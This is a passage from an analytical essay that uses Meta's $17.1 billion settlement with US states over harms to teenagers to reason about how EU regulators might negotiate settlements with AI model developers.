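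The larger case settled eight days into the trial, after more than two years of talks. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had begun testifying, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to follow. The timing fits the prediction that many cases settle just before a deadline, though one case can't confirm it. The judge approved the agreement after a hearing, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

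Meta may not have to pay the full $17.1 billion of its settlement. The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that about $5.3 billion is due only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and pay the same amount between them. The remaining $12 billion or so, spread over ten years, equals 6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. That percentage is still twice the 3% of turnover that the AI Act allows as a fine on a model developer.

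The states had sought about $200 billion, but the ratio between that figure and the payment is weak evidence of their chances of winning. Meta also agreed to limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, and to block them from midnight to 6 a.m. According to the California Attorney General's Office, an independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's records and can raise concerns directly with the attorneys general. Some of the limits become stricter if rival platforms accept similar terms. Teenagers spending less time on its apps could cost Meta far more than the payments.

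The leak started, or at least sped up, the process that led to this result, but the states needed their own evidence to finish it. Haugen's complaints to the SEC do not appear to have led to any penalty. The same documents therefore led to very different results depending on which authority acted on them and whether its law covered the conduct described.

### Where AI cases will differ

Whistleblowers file more than a thousand new suits a year under the False Claims Act, so lawyers on both sides have a good idea of what a typical case is worth. Only about ten companies train the most capable AI models. Lawyers negotiating the first settlements with them will have no comparable cases to go by, and those settlements will set expectations for later ones.

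The AI Office will also deal with the same few companies repeatedly, while the bargaining models mostly describe a single dispute. Suppose the invented developer expects four more cases and believes the first settlement will set the amount for the rest. Overpaying by €20 million now would cost it €100 million across all five cases, so it might fight a case it would otherwise settle. Repeated dealings can also build the trust that makes developers willing to open their files.

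Several authorities may pursue a developer for the same conduct. Meta's agreement with the states did not end the New Mexico case or the claims of school districts, and Meta is also appealing a Los Angeles verdict of $4.2 million over harm to one teenager, according to DT Next. In the invented case, settling with the Commission saves the two sides €30 million in costs. If an admission in Brussels added more than €30 million to what the developer expected to pay in California and New York, no settlement sum would suit both sides. The authorities could avoid this by negotiating together, as 51 attorneys general did with Meta, or the Commission could accept binding commitments without an admission.

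Political pressure could also affect settlement terms. In September 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened a trade investigation in response. A Commission that feared tariffs might accept a weak settlement in a strong case. The settlement amount would then be a poor guide to the value of the leaked evidence and a poor precedent for later cases.

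In AI cases the remedy will often matter more than the fine. If half of the invented developer's €10 billion turnover depended on the model, withdrawing it from sale for 22 days would lose the developer about €300 million in sales, as much as the maximum fine. The developer may therefore agree to pay more to keep the model on sale, even if it is unsafe. Officials who think mainly about the size of the payment could accept such a deal too easily.

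Conditions on future conduct can also help officials learn what the developer knows. Suppose the AI Office asks the developer to hand over the test logs for every new model within a week of release. This is a much greater burden on a developer that plans to skip its tests than on one that runs them. If the developer would rather pay an extra €20 million than accept the condition, the Office has good reason to look at its next model.
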